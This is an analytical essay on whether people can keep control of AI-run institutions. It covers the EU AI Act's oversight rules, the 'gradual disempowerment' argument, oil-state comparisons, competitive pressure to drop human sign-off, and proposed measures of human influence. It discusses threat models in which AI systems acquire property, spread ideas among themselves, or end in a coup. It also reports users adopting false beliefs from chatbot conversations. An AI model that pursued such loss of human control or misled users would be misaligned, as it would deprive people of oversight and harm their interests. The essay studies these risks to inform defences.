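Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires that people be able to oversee AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk. According to Mitchell and colleagues, overseers must be able to watch for anomalies, interpret the system's output, and stay alert to automation bias. They must also be able to intervene, and to disregard, override or reverse that output.

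An approver who signs everything would not meet these rules. But most of the rules concern what overseers are able to do, and the testers in Anthropic's experiment were able to refuse every dangerous command. Mitchell and colleagues object that such rules do little to establish whether people can realistically meet these demands at each decision. A regulator could test this by asking companies to plant errors and report how many their overseers catch.

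The duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed them to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

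## Whether the right to choose would last

Legislators who can postpone a duty to keep people in charge of machines can also repeal it. People will keep the job of choosing goals only while somebody has a reason to keep them in it. In January 2025, Kulveit and five co-authors, including Raymond Douglas, David Krueger and David Duvenaud, argued that most of those reasons would fade as machines took over people's work. They call this gradual disempowerment, and it does not require any machine to disobey.

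### Why institutions have served people

The argument starts from the claim that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well at present, though nothing guarantees this. People influence them partly through deliberate choices, such as votes and purchases, and partly by being useful. Companies need workers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and ideas spread only if people repeat them. Kulveit and colleagues think this second kind of influence is easy to overlook because no society has ever had to do without it.

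Suppose a mayor wants a road through a poor district as a favour to a friend. Engineers have to draw the plans, police have to clear the houses and taxpayers have to pay for it, and any of them might refuse. If machines drew the plans, cleared the houses and earned the city's revenue, the residents could still vote, but they would no longer have engineers, police or taxpayers who might help them by refusing.

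Votes and purchases would then also lose some of their influence. A worker who loses her wages has less to spend, so companies have less reason to cater to her. A strike achieves little if machines keep working. Selectors would have no work to withhold if someone ignored them, so they would have to rely entirely on their deliberate choices.

Machines would also respond more efficiently to incentives that already work against people. Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, gave the example of clickbait on the 80,000 Hours podcast. Viewers regret the time they spend on it and makers know they are producing it, but a maker who switches to long educational videos loses viewers. Even if every maker had a loyal AI system that pursued the goals they chose, the market would still reward clickbait, and hardly anyone would get the market they wanted.

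Losses in one system then spread to others. A company that has replaced its staff can spend the savings on lobbying against rules that require human approval. If it succeeds, its competitors can replace their staff too. Culture could shift in the same direction. Duvenaud points out that groups with very harmful customs used to lose out to other groups. His extreme example is the Cathars, a medieval Christian sect that rejected violence and sex. That check is weaker in a rich, global culture. It would be weaker still if machines passed ideas to one another, because an idea could then spread without benefiting any person.

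In the final step, people can no longer command resources or influence what happens, and perhaps cannot even get what they need to live. Kulveit and colleagues consider this an existential catastrophe.

*Preconditions of gradual disempowerment* questions whether institutions serve people as well as Kulveit and colleagues assume. If they don't, people's means of correcting them may already be too weak, and remedies that rely on those means could fail. Duvenaud concedes part of this, since he thinks people's control over their governments is already very weak. But if citizens of a democracy are treated well mainly because they are useful, they have more to lose from automation than they would if their votes protected them.

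### What would keep an institution asking

The city has several reasons to ask its residents or their council what they want:

| Why the city asks | What would end this reason |
|---|---|
| It needs their work | Machines do the work |
| It needs their taxes | Automated companies pay most of the tax |
| It needs police who will carry out its decisions | Machines enforce them |
| It needs to know what people want | The planner can predict their answers |
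| The law requires it | Legislators repeal the law, or nobody enforces it |
| The residents own the planner | Courts stop protecting their property |

Technical progress alone could remove the need for people's work, taxes, obedience and answers. Law and ownership are harder to remove, because that takes a political decision or a failure to enforce the rules. Much of the dispute about gradual disempowerment is therefore about whether law and ownership would last if people were no longer needed in these ways.

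Duvenaud doubts that the right to choose would last. He told 80,000 Hours that Western states have treated their citizens well for the last two or three centuries because they needed them, and because freedom and private property were the best way to achieve growth. "Life can only get so bad when you're needed," he said. He expects that people living on a basic income from the state would become something like full-time activists, since campaigning for a larger payment would be their only way to get ahead. Governments would then have a reason to reduce their citizens' influence. One could also read this as a sign of the citizens' strength, because a government that fears activists still has to take them into account.

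Pensioners offer some evidence that law can be enough to protect people even when few employers need their work. Democracies pay them pensions, and politicians compete for their votes. But no country has yet had a population that is nearly all retired. Pensioners today live among workers who expect to retire one day and who staff the courts and tax offices.

### What oil money does to democracy

Kulveit and colleagues compare an automated country with a rentier state, which gets most of its income from a resource such as oil instead of from taxes on its people. Such a government can ignore its citizens because it doesn't depend on their productivity.

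Suppose a city collects $80 million a year in taxes from its residents and spends $40 million on services for them. If a fifth of the residents leave in protest, the city loses $16 million in taxes and saves $8 million on services, so it is $8 million worse off. Now suppose automated companies pay most of the city's taxes and the residents pay only $10 million. If a fifth of the residents leave, the city loses $2 million in taxes and still saves $8 million on services, so it is $6 million better off. Threatening to leave no longer protects the residents, because the city would gain money if they left.

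Whether oil has this effect is disputed. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), the political scientist Michael Ross compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997. He found that countries that relied more on oil exports tended to be less democratic, and suggested that rulers used the money to keep taxes low and pay for security forces.

Ten years later, *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* by Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo challenged this finding. Countries with oil may differ from others in many ways that have nothing to do with oil, so Haber and Menaldo followed individual countries over time, using data from as far back as 1800. They found that relying on oil and minerals did not promote dictatorship in the long run and might even do the opposite.

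Jørgen Juel Andersen and Ross replied in *The Big Oil Change* (2014) that looking at the whole period together obscures a change in the 1970s, when many governments took control of their oil industries from foreign companies and began to keep far more of the income. They reanalysed Haber and Menaldo's data and found that oil had hindered transitions to democracy since then, though not before.

If this argument is right, whether a government receives the money from a resource directly matters more than whether the country is rich in it. The comparison would fit a state that owned its AI systems and needed no other revenue, but it would fit less well if the profits went to millions of shareholders whom the state still had to tax.

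The finding also concerns dictatorships that stay dictatorships, which is different from democracies that collapse. Norway was a stable democracy before it found large oil fields in 1969, and it has remained one. A democracy that automates its economy would start out more like Norway than Saudi Arabia. But Norway still needs teachers, nurses, police and soldiers. AI might replace them, which oil can't do, so the evidence from oil could understate the danger.

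### Sixty-one decisions to one

Competition might remove selectors even where everyone would like to keep them. Suppose two freight companies use the same AI system to choose loads and prices, and it takes one minute per decision. At the first company, a person then spends 60 minutes checking each decision before it takes effect. The second company has no human check, so it makes 61 decisions in the time the first takes to make one.

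This assumes that the first company's system sits idle while a person reads. If the system keeps working, the company can match its competitor's volume by hiring 60 reviewers, but every load still leaves an hour late. If reviewers are paid $50 an hour, checking also adds $50 to the cost of every decision.

The company could instead check only some decisions. If people review a share *s* of them, the average time per decision is

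1 + 60*s*

minutes. Checking one decision in 100 brings this down to 1.6 minutes, so the competitor is only 1.6 times as fast. The selector survives, but has no say in the other 99 decisions.

Subramanyam Sahoo's *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) extends this reasoning to public institutions. Sahoo argues that once machines allocate resources, human deliberation looks like an expensive bottleneck, so institutions "rationally optimize it away". As institutions delegate more, people's own ability to decide weakens until they can no longer contest the machines' decisions and the loss becomes irreversible. Sahoo does not support each step with data. The software company that He and colleagues studied provides some evidence for the first part of the argument, since human review became less common there while staff were trying to double their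 output. But the company chose that target without being forced to by a competitor.

The harm from waiting for human approval depends heavily on how long the rest of the work takes. An hour's delay would badly hurt a company that trades electricity by the minute, but it hardly matters for a road that takes two years to build, because it adds less than 0.01 percent to the total time. Competition therefore threatens a trader's right to approve decisions much more than a council's right to vote on a new road.

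### When sign-off still pays

A company has a financial reason to keep human sign-off if

*p* × *c* × *L* > *k*

where *p* is the chance that a decision is seriously wrong, *c* is the chance that the reviewer catches the error, *L* is what the error would cost the company, and *k* is the cost of the review. Suppose the freight company's system makes one serious error in 1,000 decisions, a reviewer catches half of them, and a review costs $50. Sign-off then pays if an error would cost the company more than $100,000. If reviewers caught only 13.6 percent, like the testers in Anthropic's experiment, the figure would be about $370,000.

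Liability law affects *L*. An error might do $1 million of damage to other people while costing the company only $50,000. A review would then save the company $25 on average, less than the $50 it costs. If courts made the company pay for all the damage, the average saving would rise to $500, and the company would have a good reason to keep its reviewers. But if the system improved until it made one serious error in 100,000 decisions, the average saving would fall to $5 even under full liability, too little to protect the reviewers' jobs.

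A law can also require a person to sign. This would stop the second freight company from operating without sign-off, but the companies would still compete over how quickly their people signed. A reviewer who spends six seconds on each decision brings the total time to 1.1 minutes, about 55 times as fast as a colleague who takes an hour. Reviewers would therefore be under pressure to sign without judging carefully, unless regulators also tested whether they caught mistakes. A government can apply such a law to every company that sells in the country but not to a foreign army, so sign-off may be hardest to keep in war.

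Many people would want a human judge, teacher or priest even if a machine gave better answers, and they may insist on one. But Duvenaud expects that once machines are much better at surgery, patients will see using a human surgeon as irresponsible, like letting a child operate. Customers are more likely to protect the selector's job where they value contact with a person than where they only want the best result.

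### Who would own the machines

The most direct objection is that people would still own everything. *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment* grants that people may stop earning wages, but points out that some would own capital, which AI systems could invest for them. If machines earned no wages, all income would go to the owners of capital, who are people. If machines did earn wages, competition might push wages down to the cost of running the machines, because companies can build more computers quickly. And if machines earned a lot, governments could tax them.

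Suppose machines earn 80 percent of all income and people earn 20 percent from their investments. A 50 percent tax on the machines' income, paid out to people, would raise people's share to 60 percent. This would work only if people still controlled the government that set the tax. It would also make that government depend on machines for most of its revenue, which worries people who compare such governments to oil states.

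Critics add that owners, like the company directors with honest advisers, would notice if they were losing control and would vote to keep it. People would also decide what the computers ran, as long as the systems were honest enough for owners to find out what the systems were doing. In an election, a candidate who promised to feed people would presumably defeat one who wanted to spend everything on more computers. These critics want a plausible story in which each step makes sense for the people taking it, yet nobody ends up with power.

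The objection is weaker if machines can own property. As *Consider granting AIs freedom* notes, AI systems with their own goals might ask for that right. Governments could refuse, and aligned systems might never ask. But a machine may not need formal rights if a person lets it use their name and bank account. Owners can also become passive. Most people with a pension fund have little idea which companies it invests in, let alone what those companies are doing.

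Even critics who think ownership would last expect a smaller group to benefit. *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment* predicts that economic power will become much more concentrated among people, but that humanity as a whole will keep it. In a discussion of *The risk of gradual disempowerment from AI*, one commenter similarly calls the process a problem but "not really an existential threat by itself", and credits Ryan Greenblatt and Fabien Roger with summarising this view.

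A resident with no shares may find it hard to tell whether power is moving to a few owners or nobody is in control, since the resident doesn't make the decisions in either case. The difference matters more for remedies. Limits on wealth and stronger elections would directly address a shift of power to a few owners. If nobody is in control, even the owners have reason to want a remedy, which might make one easier to pass.

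### Duvenaud's replies

Duvenaud calls honest AI advisers the biggest reason for hope. They could explain what is happening and help people to organise, but he told 80,000 Hours that this might not be enough, for two reasons. First, people can foresee a disaster and still fail to prevent it, as before the First World War, and companies grow more bureaucratic as they age even though everyone involved can see it happening. Second, governments might keep fully loyal AI systems for themselves and allow citizens only restricted versions, which would refuse to help plan an effective protest.

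The example of bureaucracy supports his argument less than it seems to. Companies become bureaucratic, but customers can move to younger ones, so the damage stays limited. His argument requires a failure that affects every institution at once, or one that people cannot escape.

He expects the case for people's property to look weaker over time. If the same resources could support millions of virtual beings, reserving them for people might seem wasteful or even prejudiced. Fast-growing institutions might regard people as "meddlesome parasites" who demand a large share of the economy and contribute nothing. This is speculative and assumes that institutions would listen to such arguments more than to their human owners. It also depends partly on whether virtual beings could have morally important lives.

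Duvenaud accepts that people could live well for a long time in a vulnerable position. Citizens of some Gulf monarchies, for example, have enjoyed generous benefits for decades while having little political power. He worries about what would protect people if the arrangement changed. He thinks people will probably lose influence gradually until machines do much of the military's work, and that a coup or some other sudden seizure of power will then follow. If so, those who predict gradual disempowerment and those who predict a concentration of power may be describing different stages of the same process.

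### Whether people would resist

Petr Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, thinks the whole account leaves out politics. In *Why do we need social singularity* (2026), he objects that Kulveit and colleagues describe only feedback that makes matters worse. In their scenario, society slides towards catastrophe without serious opposition, which would be unusual for a change of this size.

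People also respond to what they expect. A sound bank can fail if enough customers believe it will and withdraw their money. Jedlička argues that the expectation of very powerful AI could cause a similar break in society, which he calls a social singularity, before the technology arrives. Protest movements might stop automation in some countries while others continued. A warning about gradual disempowerment could therefore help to prevent it.

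The possibility that people will resist is a good reason to doubt forecasts of a smooth decline, but resistance could fail. Strikes and mass protests work partly because governments need workers and are unsure whether soldiers will fire on a crowd. People who resist while machines still depend on them would have much more leverage than later generations. Resistance therefore makes gradual disempowerment less likely if people become alarmed early, but this objection has less force if life stays comfortable until their work no longer matters.

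### What the researchers propose

Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring and strengthening human influence, and limiting that of AI. Governments could require human oversight of critical decisions and restrict machines' ownership of assets. They could also tax income from AI, share the revenue among people, and use some of it to subsidise human participation in important work. Under such a policy, a city might receive a grant for employing engineers who still design junctions, which would settle the finance committee's doubts about them.

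They also propose faster and more representative democratic procedures, and AI systems whose output people can understand. AI delegates could speak for people in negotiations too fast for humans to follow, and could answer questions on their behalf in seconds instead of an hour. But residents would then be choosing the delegate's goals, while the delegate chose the planner's, and they would have to check that the delegate represented them properly.

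Most of these remedies are laws, so they depend on people's deliberate influence, which would weaken if the argument is right. But people could pass the laws while they still have that influence. A law that requires a large majority to repeal might outlast the political will behind it, though somebody would still have to enforce it.

### Attempts to measure human influence

Nobody has yet published a long-running measure of how much influence people have over automated institutions. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) notes that the field still needs a formal framework that clearly defines gradual disempowerment. The paper warns that small losses of control over military systems might go unnoticed until people have given up their authority. With a clearer definition, researchers could use long-term studies to detect a decline earlier.

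Figures on the use of AI are a poor measure of how much control people keep. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* notes that people who use AI to write all their code may have gained power, because they can now build far more. It suggests combining such figures with interviews and other social research. Anthropic's estimate that Claude leads 26 percent of its AI research, for example, does not show whether staff could change the direction of that work.

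Sharma and colleagues come closer. They tracked signs that users had adopted false beliefs from their conversations with Claude, and found a marked increase from June 2025 in the conversations that users had rated. Signs that a user was in a vulnerable state also became more common, with moderate cases reaching about 4 percent by November 2025. The study measures change over time, but it covers private conversations, and the users who submit ratings may have changed. Moon and Boudreaux, researchers at RAND, recommend tracking who belongs to the groups that can settle a decision, but no series of results has been published so far.

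*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) proposes a formal index for one person with an AI adviser. The index is

*D* = *V*(alone at the start) − *V*(expected now)

where *V* measures how well the person does by the goals she had at the beginning. Suppose a commuter could originally have reached a value of 8 by planning her own journeys, and now expects 9 with her adviser's help. Her index is −1, so by this measure she has lost nothing. Yet if she has become so dependent that she could reach only 3 while ignoring the adviser, she is much more exposed than before. The paper therefore also considers what people can secure by their own choices, and shows that this falls under its assumptions as the adviser's influence grows. An index for the council would need both numbers, because good roads could hide a worsening fallback.

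Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues propose a broader measure in *The AI Power Disparity Index*, which would combine several indicators of how power is shifting among the groups that build, use and live with AI. The index is better suited to the worry that power will become concentrated than to the worry that nobody will be in charge. It should rise if AI companies gain power over their users, but it was not designed to show whether the companies' own directors still control the AI systems.

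### What would count as evidence

Comfortable lives and quiet politics would be consistent with either view, since both expect that people could be content for a long time. More useful evidence would come from places where one of the reasons to consult people has already disappeared, such as countries whose governments have come to rely on taxes from automated companies. If these governments cut spending on schools and ignored election results more often than similar governments that still relied on taxes from wages, this would support Kulveit and colleagues. If they remained just as responsive for several decades, it would count against them.

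Companies could provide an earlier test. If competition is what makes them drop human sign-off, it should disappear first where an hour's delay is expensive, even when managers and customers want to keep it. If it disappears just as quickly where delay costs almost nothing, fashion or cost-cutting is a better explanation. If some companies later restore sign-off without losing business, that would be evidence that the change is reversible.

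Researchers would learn more from failed attempts to change a system's goals than from people who are satisfied with the goals they chose. Suppose the owners of an automated company voted for a less profitable goal. If the company adopted it and survived, owners would still have real power, though perhaps only very few people would be owners. If competitors drove the company out of business, or lenders forced it to reverse the decision, the owners would have lost most of their choice even though they kept their votes. One such case would prove little, but if it happened repeatedly to the largest owners in many industries, the claim that power had merely passed to them would be hard to defend.
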